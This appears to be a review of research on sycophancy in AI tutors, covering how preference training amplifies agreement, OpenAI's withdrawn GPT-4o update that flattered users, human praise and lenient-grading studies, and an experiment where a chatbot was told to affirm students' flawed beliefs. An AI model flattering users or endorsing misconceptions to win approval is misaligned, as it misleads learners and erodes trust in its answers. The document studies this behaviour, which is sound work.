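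P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B - score of A))

If people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, it must score about 0.41 higher than the correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training then does to the assistant. In the simplest case, where every agreeing reply has one score and every correction has another, their result reduces to:

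odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p / (1 - p))^β

Here p is the share of people who prefer agreement, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the assistant originally agrees with this misconception 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and p is 60%. After training, it agrees 27% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 5. So a mild preference among raters can lead the assistant to agree most of the time. If only 40% of people prefer agreement, training with β = 5 instead cuts the rate from 20% to 3%.

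Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less on the others, as the theory predicts.

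### Do people prefer agreement?

Human preferences encourage sycophancy to some extent, but not uniformly. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 choices between pairs of replies and found that matching the user's views was one of the better predictors of which reply people preferred. People also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before it began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

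The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the most difficult misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. This suggests that preference training rewards a tutor more often for dropping a bare correction than for dropping a well-explained one.

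Bhattacharjee and colleagues further weaken the simple explanation that people prefer agreement. In three large sets of human choices, people chose the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, one set favoured agreement by 23.4 points and another favoured disagreement by 2.3. The preference seems to depend heavily on who does the rating and what they think their job is.

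People may like agreement more when the subject is their own conduct. In the three experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2,405 participants in total), people rated replies 9–15% higher in quality when the replies took their side in a personal dispute. They also trusted the AI more, and in the two experiments that presented the replies as an AI's, they said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Some described an AI that simply agreed with them as "objective" or "fair".

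Those figures probably overstate how much learners would prefer sycophantic agreement to a kind correction. In the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the non-sycophantic version of the AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and none of the experiments included a neutral reply. Correcting a variable's starting value is also much less personal than a moral judgment.

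AI raters can introduce the same bias. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for various desirable qualities. Its rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate [the user's] views". A small model trained with these rules agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained with rules for the opposite quality. The average difference across 20 qualities was 3 points, but the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to cause trouble. Anyone who trains a tutor to be supportive would benefit from checking how the grading rules define supportiveness.

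### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has described a case where this kind of training appears to have gone wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

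OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the required evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

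OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data mattered. The case isn't specific to programming lessons, but a company could make the same mistake if it chose between two versions of an AI tutor by asking which one students liked more.

### Is it always wrong to give way?

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a tutor which abandons a correction under pressure has failed at safety, and they reply to three objections.

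Kasneci and Kasneci call it a safety problem when a tutor abandons a correct objection, because students trust the tutor and seldom check what it tells them. The tutor can then entrench a misconception just when the student needs a correction. They don't apply the label to ordinary factual errors. Some people would instead call this a quality problem, which better prompts or product design could fix. Whether "safety" is the right word depends partly on how much harm results, which Kasneci and Kasneci haven't measured. The word matters in practice because companies are readier to delay a release over safety than over quality. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

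Deferring to a teacher can also be right, for example when a course uses its own notation. Kasneci and Kasneci count deference as a failure only when the tutor endorses or obscures a misconception it should correct. Notes that start `best` at 0 are correct for a lesson on exam marks between 0 and 100. A tutor that hasn't seen the lesson can explain when starting at 0 works, without declaring the notes right or wrong.

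In some subjects, it is harder to tell whether a tutor should have kept its objection. In one of their examples, a student's notes say that a minimum wage has no effect on employment, and the tutor fails for deferring to them. Yet the reply that passed conceded that some empirical studies support the notes. Programming disagreements are usually easier to settle, because the student can run `largest([-4, -1])` and see 0 instead of -1.

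The remaining objection is that correction can discourage students, so a softer answer may teach better. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that feedback sometimes does harm and that tutors should be tactful, but they argue that a tutor can soften its wording and keep the correction, as in the replies that passed their test. That is a good answer for a single exchange. But a learner who begs not to hear that they're wrong again may have heard it many times already, and the dialogues in EduFrameTrap end too early to show whether that learner carries on.

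## What did research on human praise and lenient marking find?

Students of lenient markers tend to learn slightly less, although leniency at the pass mark keeps some weaker students in school. In one experiment, inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to choose easier tasks and children with high self-esteem to choose harder ones. Praise in general has little average effect on achievement. All of this evidence is about human teaching, mostly in schools, so it applies to AI feedback on code only by analogy. Some of the harm from lenient marking may also depend on the marks counting towards a qualification, which an AI's comments seldom do.

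### Why feedback sometimes makes people worse

People who get feedback usually do better than people who get none, but sometimes they do worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis, meaning it pooled the results of earlier studies. According to Hattie and Timperley, it covered 131 studies and 12,652 people, and every study had a control group. Feedback raised performance by 0.38 standard deviations on average, but 32% of the 470 effects were negative. That is a large share, although some of those effects are probably due to chance, since a study needed only ten participants to qualify.

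Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well the closer it moves a person's attention to the self. A person who gets feedback may think about how to do the task, how hard to try, or themselves. "What is in `best` before the loop starts?" keeps a learner's attention on the code, while "You think like a real engineer!" and "Sloppy" draw it to the self. The theory therefore predicts that praise and criticism can fail for the same reason.

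The average effects, in standard deviations, mostly fit this:

| Feature of the feedback | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Praise about the task | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Content designed to discourage | -0.14 | 0.33 |
| Much threat to self-esteem (against little) | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Information on changes since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |

These figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways, so they don't prove that removing praise would raise the effect from 0.09 to 0.34. Feedback also had a much larger average effect on simple tasks (0.55) than on very complex ones (0.03). If writing a program counts as complex, even accurate feedback may help beginners less than the overall average suggests.

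Hattie and Timperley proposed a similar scheme with four levels. For `largest`, feedback on the task might be "It returns 0 for [-4, -1]". Feedback on the process might be "When you track a maximum, start from a value in the list". Feedback on self-regulation prompts learners to check their own work, for example by asking "What kind of list haven't you tried yet?" Feedback on the self might be "You're a natural". Hattie and Timperley consider this last level the least effective because it contains almost nothing a learner could use.

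Adding praise to useful comments may also do harm. Hattie and Timperley cite a 1988 study by Ruth Butler in which comments alone led to learning gains, but marks alone, comments with marks, and praise did not. This suggests a risk for AI tutors that begin each correction with a compliment. However, Hattie and Timperley think praise for how someone did the task, such as applying a concept carefully, can do some good.

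They also describe research by Kulhavy and Stock, which found that feedback had the greatest effect when people were confident in a wrong answer, because they then spent longer studying the feedback. People who were wrong but unsure largely ignored it and needed more teaching instead. A learner who firmly believes that 0 means "nothing found yet" may therefore benefit most from a correction and be harmed most by an AI that agrees.

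Accurate feedback can get in the way of learning. In a 1993 study by Simmons and Cope, also described by Hattie and Timperley, students rotated a "turtle" on the screen in Logo, a programming language for learners. When the feedback on each attempt was very specific, students couldn't build up an estimate of the rotation step by step. Less immediate feedback led to better strategies. This study is the closest to programming in this section, but Simmons and Cope varied how specific the feedback was, not how flattering.

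### How large is the average benefit?

Hattie and Timperley's average effect size for feedback was 0.79, about twice Kluger and DeNisi's. They got it by averaging 12 earlier meta-analyses, which caused two problems. A study that appeared in several of them could count more than once, and the method assumed that feedback had the same true effect in every study.

In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) went back to the original studies to fix this, removing the duplicates and allowing the true effect to vary between studies. Across 435 studies, 994 effects and more than 61,000 people, the average effect fell to 0.48. The effects varied widely, and the amount of information in the feedback explained a substantial part of the variation. Feedback also had larger effects on cognitive and physical skills than on motivation or behaviour.

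The effect of 0.48 mostly compares feedback with no feedback, so it doesn't measure how much a learner loses when feedback is inflated. Some of the studies only compared the same learners before and after, which can include progress they would have made anyway. But the finding about information suggests looking for harm in what feedback leaves out. A reply that explains the bug in `largest` gives the learner most of what they need even if it also overpraises the code, and modest praise doesn't make up for leaving the bug out.

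### Praise for ability or for effort

The most famous experiments on praise, six studies of elementary-school children that Mueller and Dweck published in 1998, compared praise for intelligence with praise for effort. Children worked on challenging problems, then heard either "You must be smart at these problems" or "You must have worked hard at these problems." The psychologist Eddie Brummelman describes this line of work in *The Praise Paradox*, published in Behavioral Scientist.

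Children praised for being smart then preferred easy problems. After a setback, they decided they lacked the ability, gave up and did badly. Children praised for effort preferred hard problems, and after a setback they tried again and improved. Brummelman's explanation is that if success means a child is smart, failure means the child isn't.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. In one by Li Zhao, also described in *The Praise Paradox*, children played a guessing game and were told either "You are so smart" or "You did very well this time". The experimenter then told them not to peek at the answers and left the room. The children told they were smart were about 20% more likely to peek. Corpus and Good (2020) reviewed two decades of research and report similar results for enjoyment, willingness to take on challenges, alertness to errors, and shame after failure.

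They also give a reason not to replace every "You're brilliant" with "Great effort!" Effort praise can sound like a consolation prize or a sign of low ability, especially to adolescents. Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues had found something similar decades earlier. According to Hattie and Timperley, older students in Meyer's studies took praise after a success as a sign that the teacher thought their ability was low, and criticism after a failure as a sign that the teacher thought it was high. Younger students took praise as a sign of high ability and criticism as a sign of low ability.

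These experiments didn't directly test inflated praise, since both kinds of praise can be deserved or excessive. But an AI that tells a beginner they "think like a real engineer" is giving the kind of praise that did worse, and it may be doing so when the code is wrong.

### One extra word of praise

In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) first studied who receives inflated praise. In an online experiment, 712 adults, most of them parents, read descriptions of six imaginary children and wrote how they would praise each one. About 33% of their praise was inflated when the child had low self-esteem, compared with 18% when the child had high self-esteem.

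Parents did much the same at home. The researchers filmed 114 parents giving their children 12 arithmetic exercises. In about five minutes, the average parent praised the child six times, and a quarter of the praise was inflated. Children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise, even after the researchers allowed for how many answers the children got right. AI models may do something similar, at least when they comment on essays. Tan and colleagues found that the models gave more praise to students described as unmotivated or learning-disabled.

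The main experiment took place in a science museum in the Netherlands, with 240 children aged 8 to 12:

1. Each child filled in a six-item questionnaire about self-esteem, then copied Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*.

2. The experimenter took the drawing to a "professional painter" in another room. The painter didn't exist, but the children had seen him introduce himself on video.

3. The experimenter came back with a note from the painter. Chance decided whether the note said "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", "You made a beautiful drawing!" or nothing about the drawing.

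4. The child chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, each with an easy and a difficult version. The experimenter explained that the difficult ones would bring more mistakes and more learning.

On average, the notes made no difference to how many difficult figures the children chose. But compared with "beautiful", "incredibly beautiful" made children with low self-esteem choose fewer difficult figures and children with high self-esteem choose more. For each additional standard deviation of self-esteem, the effect of "incredibly" shifted by about half a figure out of four toward choosing more difficult figures.

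The children rated the inflated note as no less sincere than the others, and those with low self-esteem didn't take it as a sign that the painter thought they lacked talent. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that the word "incredibly" sets a standard the child has to keep meeting, so children who fear failure avoid being tested against it, while confident children welcome the test.

The evidence is weaker than the result's fame might suggest. The drop in challenge-seeking was statistically significant only for children more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average in self-esteem, or about one child in ten if scores were normally distributed. Those children weren't necessarily unhappy with themselves, because the cut-off was about 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. The increase was significant for children more than half a standard deviation above the average, or about three in ten.

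Brummelman and colleagues also counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect", whether or not the drawing deserved it. The study found a change in how difficult a figure children were willing to try just after a single note, which doesn't show that they learned less.

In a longer follow-up, which Brummelman describes in *The Praise Paradox*, he and other colleagues observed families at home and found that the more inflated praise parents gave, the lower the child's self-esteem was, even 18 months later. Modest praise didn't predict lower self-esteem. The researchers didn't assign parents to inflate their praise, so part of the link may come from something else, such as early signs of insecurity that the questionnaires missed.

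Undeserved success can also leave people unsure what they did right. Hattie and Timperley cite work by Berglas and Jones on self-handicapping, which means creating an obstacle for oneself in advance as an excuse for failing. Berglas and Jones traced it to receiving plenty of rewards without knowing what they were for. A beginner who gets "Amazing!" for every function, good or bad, is in a similar position but may not react the same way.

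### How a marking standard affects effort

Lenient marking can change how hard students work even if they know it is lenient. Students who know that 80 will earn an A have less reason to aim for 90. But students who think a standard is out of reach have little reason to try, so lowering it may make some of them work harder. The economists Costrell (1994) and Betts (1998) both concluded that a change in standards could raise effort for some students and lower it for others.

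Bowden, Rodriguez and Weingarten, in *Supplemental Appendix for "The Unintended Consequences of Academic Leniency"*, give a simple model of this. Students care about the letter grade and not the exact score, studying raises the score by less and less, and luck also plays a part. In the model, the amount of studying that suits a student best comes to:

effort = constant × ability × (total value of the grades still in doubt)

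A grade is in doubt if reaching it depends on the student's effort and luck. Suppose that getting a C instead of a D is worth 2 to a student, a B another 3, and an A another 4. A strong student who is sure of a C, but not of a B or an A, has 3 + 4 = 7 at stake. If an easier scale guarantees the B, only the 4 for the A is left, so effort falls by 43%.

A weaker student is sure of a D, might get a C or a B, and has no chance of an A. Using invented values of 2 for the C and 3 for the B, that student has 5 at stake. If an easier scale guarantees the C and brings the A, worth 4, within reach, the amount at stake rises to 7 and effort rises by 40%. If the scale guarantees the C but leaves the A out of reach, the amount at stake falls to 3 and effort falls by 40%. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether leniency helps.

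The model assumes that students know the standard, so lenient marking changes their incentives without misleading them. It doesn't cover the beginner who doesn't recognise the leniency, gets "9/10" for `largest` and wrongly concludes that the function works. In a school, a generous mark can both change students' incentives and give them false information.

### Generous grades and generous passes

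*Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of leniency. A teacher with general leniency gives higher grades across the board. A teacher with pass-mark leniency turns Fs into Ds so that students get credit for the course. A teacher can be lenient in one way but not the other, for instance by giving many As but failing anyone who doesn't hand in the work.

To measure general leniency, the researchers predicted each student's grade in maths or English from that year's standardised test and from earlier grades, test scores, absences and other details. A teacher counted as lenient if their students kept getting better grades than predicted. The researchers measured pass-mark leniency in the same way, but predicted whether the student passed. They rated each teacher using data from other years, so that one unusual class couldn't affect both the rating and the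 results.

Their data covered 868,217 high-school students in Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013, and students across Maryland from 2013 to 2023. The Maryland records also included college and earnings. The table gives the effects of one year with maths and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient. Each column holds constant the other kind of leniency and the teachers' ability to raise test scores and improve behaviour.

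| Outcome | General leniency | Pass-mark leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's test scores, Los Angeles | -0.024 SD in maths, -0.021 SD in English | No effect |
| Graduating from high school within five years, Los Angeles | -0.8 percentage points | +0.5 points (not quite significant) |
| Graduating within five years, Maryland | -0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Taking the SAT, a college entrance test | -0.5 points in both places | No effect |
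| Enrolling in college a year after high school, Maryland | -0.6 points | No effect |

A loss of 0.02 standard deviations is small, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. A similar difference in teachers' ability to raise test scores had an effect five times as large in maths and about three times as large in English. In Maryland, where high-school students took fewer standardised tests, the effect of leniency on scores was substantially smaller. General leniency was also associated with more absences and suspensions in both places.

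Leniency at the pass mark made students less likely to repeat a year, by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland. Students with below-average grades before high school got most of the benefits. More of the leniently marked students later started two-year college courses, but fewer started or finished four-year degrees. Any gain in employment was small and confined to the first few years.

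Denning and colleagues considered whether lenient teachers were teaching something that the tests missed, such as how to work in a group. If so, these teachers' students should have done better the following year, but they did worse. Both strong and weak students had lower scores. The researchers think that easier grades weakened the incentive to study, but they didn't measure study time. The same results could occur if students with inflated grades believed they had learned the material.

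### What the $213,872 means

The figure people are most likely to repeat from this research is a loss of $213,872 in earnings. That is the combined loss, over their whole working lives, for all the students one teacher teaches in a year, not the loss for each student.

Denning and colleagues found that general leniency lowered earnings by $56 to $145 a year in the first six years after high school, or about 0.9% on average. They took $522,000 as the present value of a student's lifetime earnings, which means that money earned later counts for less. A typical teacher had 92 students. They then divided by two, because the leniency measure averages a maths teacher and an English teacher:

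0.009 × $522,000 × 92 / 2 = about $216,000

The small difference from $213,872 comes from rounding the 0.9%. The lifetime loss per student is about $2,300. The estimate also assumes that the percentage loss seen in the first six years lasts for a whole career, which nobody can check yet. Mozenter's earlier study of middle-school students, which used a somewhat different measure, found no long-term effects.

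### What happened when a whole state made grades easier

Lenient teachers may differ from strict ones in other ways, so it helps to study a change in grading standards among the same teachers. In the 2015–16 school year, North Carolina's high schools moved to an easier scale, on which 90 earns an A, 80 a B, 70 a C and 60 a D. Bowden and colleagues compared students born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting kindergarten. The slightly older ones entered ninth grade a year earlier, under the old scale. Being old or young for one's class has its own effects, so the researchers subtracted the gap between such students in years when the scale hadn't changed.

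Under the easier scale, ninth-graders' average grades rose by 0.13 on a four-point scale, but their numerical marks in maths fell by 1.7 points out of 100, and they missed 1.3 more days of school. The extra absences were clearest among students in the middle third for ability, who missed about two more days. The top third missed no more than before.

The result for maths marks is less certain than it looks. Marks fell by between 2.7 and 3.7 points in each ability group, which is hard to reconcile with an overall fall of 1.7, and the overall fall wasn't statistically significant in some alternative versions of the analysis. Teachers may also have adjusted their marking, since a teacher who thinks a student deserves a B might give a lower number under the new scale than under the old one. Changes in marking can't explain the absences, though, which suggest that some students did put in less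 effort. According to Denning and colleagues, the change also lowered some students' scores on the ACT, another college entrance test.

### Strict teachers, or good ones?

Gershenson (2020), in *End the "Easy A"*, reports a much larger effect of strict marking. He studied about 350,000 Algebra I students in North Carolina and about 8,000 teachers. He measured each teacher's strictness by the average state exam score of the students who got a B from that teacher. If one teacher's B students average 80 and another's average 90, the second teacher is the stricter marker.

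He then compared students in the same school, grade and year. Those with the strictest quarter of teachers scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in Algebra I than those with the most lenient quarter. They were still ahead by 0.07 standard deviations in geometry one year later and by 0.09 in Algebra II two years later. Every group he looked at benefited, including students who had been weak at maths. He found no effect on whether students finished high school.

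But Ms. Banana's students might have scored 90 because she taught them well. Denning and colleagues rebuilt Gershenson's measure with their own data and found that it correlated strongly with teachers' ability to raise test scores (0.76 in Los Angeles and 0.67 in Maryland). The measure also did badly on a check for bias from differences between students. So some of the 0.17 is probably the effect of good teaching. Gershenson warns that he measured the effect of having a strict teacher, not of strictness alone.

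The two studies disagree less about later years. If teachers' strictness is normally distributed, the strictest and most lenient quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average. Gershenson's later effects then come to about 0.03 per standard deviation of strictness, which isn't far from the 0.02 in Los Angeles.

Denning and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Insler and colleagues at the US Naval Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random. Students of instructors who gave higher grades tended to do worse in follow-on courses. Random assignment rules out the explanation that strong students sought out strict instructors, but generous markers may have taught less well. To isolate the effect of marking, a trial would have to change the marks that the same instructor gives.

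A higher mark can also help the student who gets it. Denning and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Landaud and colleagues in which students whose averages were higher by chance did better in the long run. This is compatible with harm from lenient teachers, because students who know a teacher marks easily think they need to do less work, while a lucky mark improves their record without changing what they expected when they were studying.

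### What carries over to AI comments

The effects of lenient grades shouldn't be applied directly to a chatbot's verdict on `largest`, because a school grade affects whether a student passes, graduates and gets into college, and a chatbot's "9/10" doesn't. The chatbot's score therefore can't weaken the incentive to earn a real grade in the same way, but it can still mislead the learner about whether the code works. The grading studies can't separate these two effects. The comparison with lenient teachers is much closer if an AI's marks count towards a course, as they may when an instructor uses it for grading.

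The benefits of pass-mark leniency apply even less well to AI feedback. Those benefits came from getting course credit and not having to repeat a year. An AI that calls a failing program "good enough" gives the learner no credit, and the program still fails. Encouragement might keep the learner from giving up, but the research on pass marks isn't evidence for that.

The effects of praise don't depend on formal stakes, so they might carry over more easily to AI feedback. Nobody graded the children in the museum, but one word still changed what some of them chose to draw. A beginner with low confidence who hears that a first function is "incredible" might likewise avoid a harder exercise. But the children thought a professional artist had looked at their work, and a learner who has seen a chatbot call everything incredible may not take the word as seriously.

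Age matters too, but it isn't clear in which direction. Most people who learn programming from AI are older than the children in the praise experiments, and Meyer's results suggest that older learners may hear easy praise as an insult to their ability. Some of the benefit of strict marking may also have come from parents. Gershenson describes a study of Florida elementary schools by Figlio and Lucas, in which parents spent more time helping children who had strict teachers. Adult learners don't usually have that help. The undergraduates in the Naval Academy study are the closest match in age, but their marks counted.

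Adults also differ in why they are learning. Hattie and Timperley cite experiments by Van-Dijk and Kluger in which positive feedback motivated people more than negative feedback on tasks they wanted to do, but less on tasks they had to do. Generous feedback might therefore encourage someone writing a game for fun but make a student on a compulsory course relax too soon. These findings concern motivation, so they don't show whether either learner would understand `best` correctly.

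Finally, AI feedback comes much more often. A teacher may give a student a few grades a term, but learners in the *Classroom Study* submitted code about 31 times each. Frequent inflation could do more harm because it adds up, or less because learners stop believing it. Kluger and DeNisi found similar effects for frequent (0.32) and infrequent (0.39) feedback, which doesn't help much in deciding between the two. The grading studies can't answer the question either, because students mostly had a mixture of strict and lenient teachers. Having a lenient teacher one year only slightly raised the chance of having another the next in Los Angeles, and didn't raise it at all in Maryland. Someone who learns to program with one overgenerous chatbot may never get a strict marker to compare it with.

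## What happened when novices debugged with a sycophantic assistant?

Students who debugged a program with a highly sycophantic chatbot barely improved it on average. With a chatbot that corrected them, the same students achieved about half of the possible improvement on a similar program. Most of them couldn't say how the two chatbots differed. This experiment, reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), is the closest thing to a direct test of inflated feedback in programming. It shows how sycophantic agreement affects students' debugging while they have the chatbot's help, but not what they can do later without it.

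### Two broken programs

The participants were 24 undergraduates, aged 20 to 23, at one university. They knew the basics of machine learning, mostly from an introductory course. They got about three answers right on average on a five-question screening quiz.

Each student debugged two short Python programs that learn from past examples to label new cases "high" or "low". One predicted people's incomes with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other predicted the quality of wines with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Both programs ran, but Bo and colleagues had planted four errors in each:

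| Program | Planted error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Ten times as many cases of one kind as of the other | Give the rarer kind more weight |
| Income | No limit on the size of the trees, so they memorise the training examples | Limit their depth |
| Income | Data split into training and test sets without shuffling | Shuffle first |
| Income | Categories such as occupation not processed correctly | Give each category its own yes/no column |
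| Wine | Measurements on wildly different scales | Rescale them |
| Wine | Settings that keep the model too simple | Loosen them |
| Wine | Slightly more cases of one kind (55 to 45) | Give the rarer kind more weight |
| Wine | A few extreme values in the training data | Remove them |

Some ideas were right for one program and wrong for the other. Rescaling the measurements was the most important fix for the wine program, but it does nothing for a random forest. The income program was overfitting (memorising its training examples), while the wine program was too simple to fit its examples well.

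### How the two chatbots worked

Each reply took two steps:

1. One AI model read the student's message, the code, the planted errors and a list of common wrong ideas. It then listed what the student seemed to believe and what the student seemed to misunderstand.

2. A second model, GPT-4.1, received these lists with the code and the conversation, but not the full solutions, and wrote the reply.

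The low-sycophancy chatbot had no further instructions, but GPT-4.1 tended to correct the student's misconceptions anyway once it had a list of them. Bo and colleagues told the high-sycophancy chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs "even if they are flawed", to supply any method the student asked for, and never to contradict the student or hint at a better answer. These instructions combine sycophantic agreement with withheld criticism. If a beginner asked such a chatbot how to make the loop in `largest` read negative numbers properly, it would presumably help rewrite the loop and leave `best = 0` alone.

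Bo and colleagues then checked that the chatbots differed in the intended way. They had GPT-4o compare the chatbots' replies to 80 questions that contained misconceptions. It judged the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the low-sycophancy chatbot more accurate 68% of the time (against 23% for the high-sycophancy one). On 80 open-ended questions, its judgments showed no significant difference in validation or accuracy. A human expert who checked 15 of the open-ended questions, however, judged the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating 63% of the time and the low-sycophancy chatbot more validating 3% of the time.

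The two chatbots scored about the same on general computer-science questions. The high-sycophancy chatbot was no warmer than the other, and when the student was wrong, an automatic classifier rated its tone as slightly more negative. The experiment therefore varied how readily the chatbot agreed with students, and didn't test inflated praise or lenient marking.

### The belief quiz

Each student studied one program's code, wrote down guesses about what was wrong, and took a quiz. The student then worked with one chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes and took the same quiz again. Afterwards, the student repeated these steps with the other program and the other chatbot. Bo and colleagues varied the pairings and the order so that neither chatbot had an advantage from an easier program or from practice.

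The quiz had 12 statements, such as "The model does not suffer from overfitting." Students rated each one from -100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), with 0 for unsure. The researchers then reversed the sign for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief. They calculated two scores:

confidence-weighted accuracy = average of the adjusted ratings

count-based accuracy = number of adjusted ratings above 0 / number of statements

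The two measures can produce different results. Suppose a student's adjusted ratings on two statements are +10 and -60 before the chat, and +70 and -10 after it. The average rises from -25 to +30 because the student is now much surer of the correct belief and has nearly given up the wrong one, but the count stays at one out of two.

### What changed, and what didn't

Bo and colleagues judged the repaired programs by their F1 score on fresh data. The F1 score is high only if a program finds most of the "high" cases and is usually right when it labels a case "high". They reported the share of the possible improvement that each student achieved:

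relative improvement = (student's F1 - starting F1) / (F1 with all repairs - starting F1)

If a program starts at 0.20 and would reach 0.60 with every repair, a student who gets it to 0.40 has achieved 50% of the possible improvement. Students averaged 4.8% with the high-sycophancy chatbot and 49.3% with the low-sycophancy one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported statistics, is about 17 to 72 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Results with the high-sycophancy chatbot had a standard deviation of 63 points, which is only possible with an average of 4.8% if some students made the program worse.

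Students' confidence-weighted accuracy improved significantly with the low-sycophancy chatbot but not with the high-sycophancy one. After adjusting for starting beliefs and other differences, Bo and colleagues estimate that the high-sycophancy chatbot lowered the final score by about 22 points. The estimated drop was about 17 points smaller for students who used chatbots a lot. These students may have learned to discount a chatbot's agreement, but the evidence is tentative because the 17-point estimate has a standard error of 8.5 and comes from splitting 24 people into two groups.

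The type of chatbot had no significant effect on the number of correct beliefs. Students seem to have become surer of correct ideas, or less sure of wrong ones, more often than they switched from a wrong idea to a correct one. In an appendix analysis, more wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with the low-sycophancy chatbot, but that test treats the 576 quiz answers as independent even though they came from only 24 people.

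On the quiz, beliefs that started out wrong didn't change significantly in either direction among students who used the high-sycophancy chatbot. On average, their mistakes went uncorrected, but they didn't become more convinced of them. This supports a weaker claim than Bo and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. Agreement might still raise confidence in other settings, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) offers a Bayesian explanation for why.

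### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Bo and colleagues also classified how each student used the advice. They counted a student as over-relying on the chatbot when the student followed it into a conceptually wrong change to the code. Over-reliance made up 47.4% of the work with the high-sycophancy chatbot and 3% with the other chatbot.

Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally, so they weren't more trusting of the sycophantic one, but the advice they relied on from it was worse. The definition of over-reliance also makes some of the gap in over-reliance inevitable, because the usual sign was a chatbot confirming a mistaken idea, which the low-sycophancy chatbot seldom did. Two researchers did the classifying, and one of them had run the sessions.

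One student began work on the wine program by asking the high-sycophancy chatbot about an irrelevant problem. The chatbot confirmed the idea and supplied code for it. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more messages trying and failing to get the code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. The crashes were evidence that something was wrong, but they led the student to debug the code rather than the idea behind it.

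Another student told the low-sycophancy chatbot that the income program couldn't be overfitting, because the data had only six features (the facts recorded about each person). The chatbot correctly objected that deep trees can memorise examples even when there are few features. The student ignored the suggested repairs and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability, still believing that overfitting might not be the problem. According to Kulhavy and Stock's work on human feedback, correction should help most when a student is confident in a mistake, but here it failed. Comparing the program's scores on its training and test data might have persuaded this student better than an explanation, since overfitting shows up as a gap between the two scores.

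### Why did so few students notice?

In interviews at the end, only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. The other 17 missed the sycophancy. Five of them noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 noticed no difference.

The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and felt they had learned about as much from each. However, they rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and they thought their programs had improved more with it. Some blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had done worse because their own questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any.

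Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic didn't help the students much. When the interviewer asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 students described ones that changed their answers to keep agreeing with the user, but eight of them had just failed to recognise the same behaviour in the experiment. The student who followed the chatbot to a dead end in the wine program was among the seven students overall who did recognise it, at least in hindsight.

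People may need to see the right answer before they can recognise bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or mixed. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the always-right one (38%). The always-wrong AI argued for wrong answers whatever the user thought, so the study concerns bad advice in general, not sycophancy.

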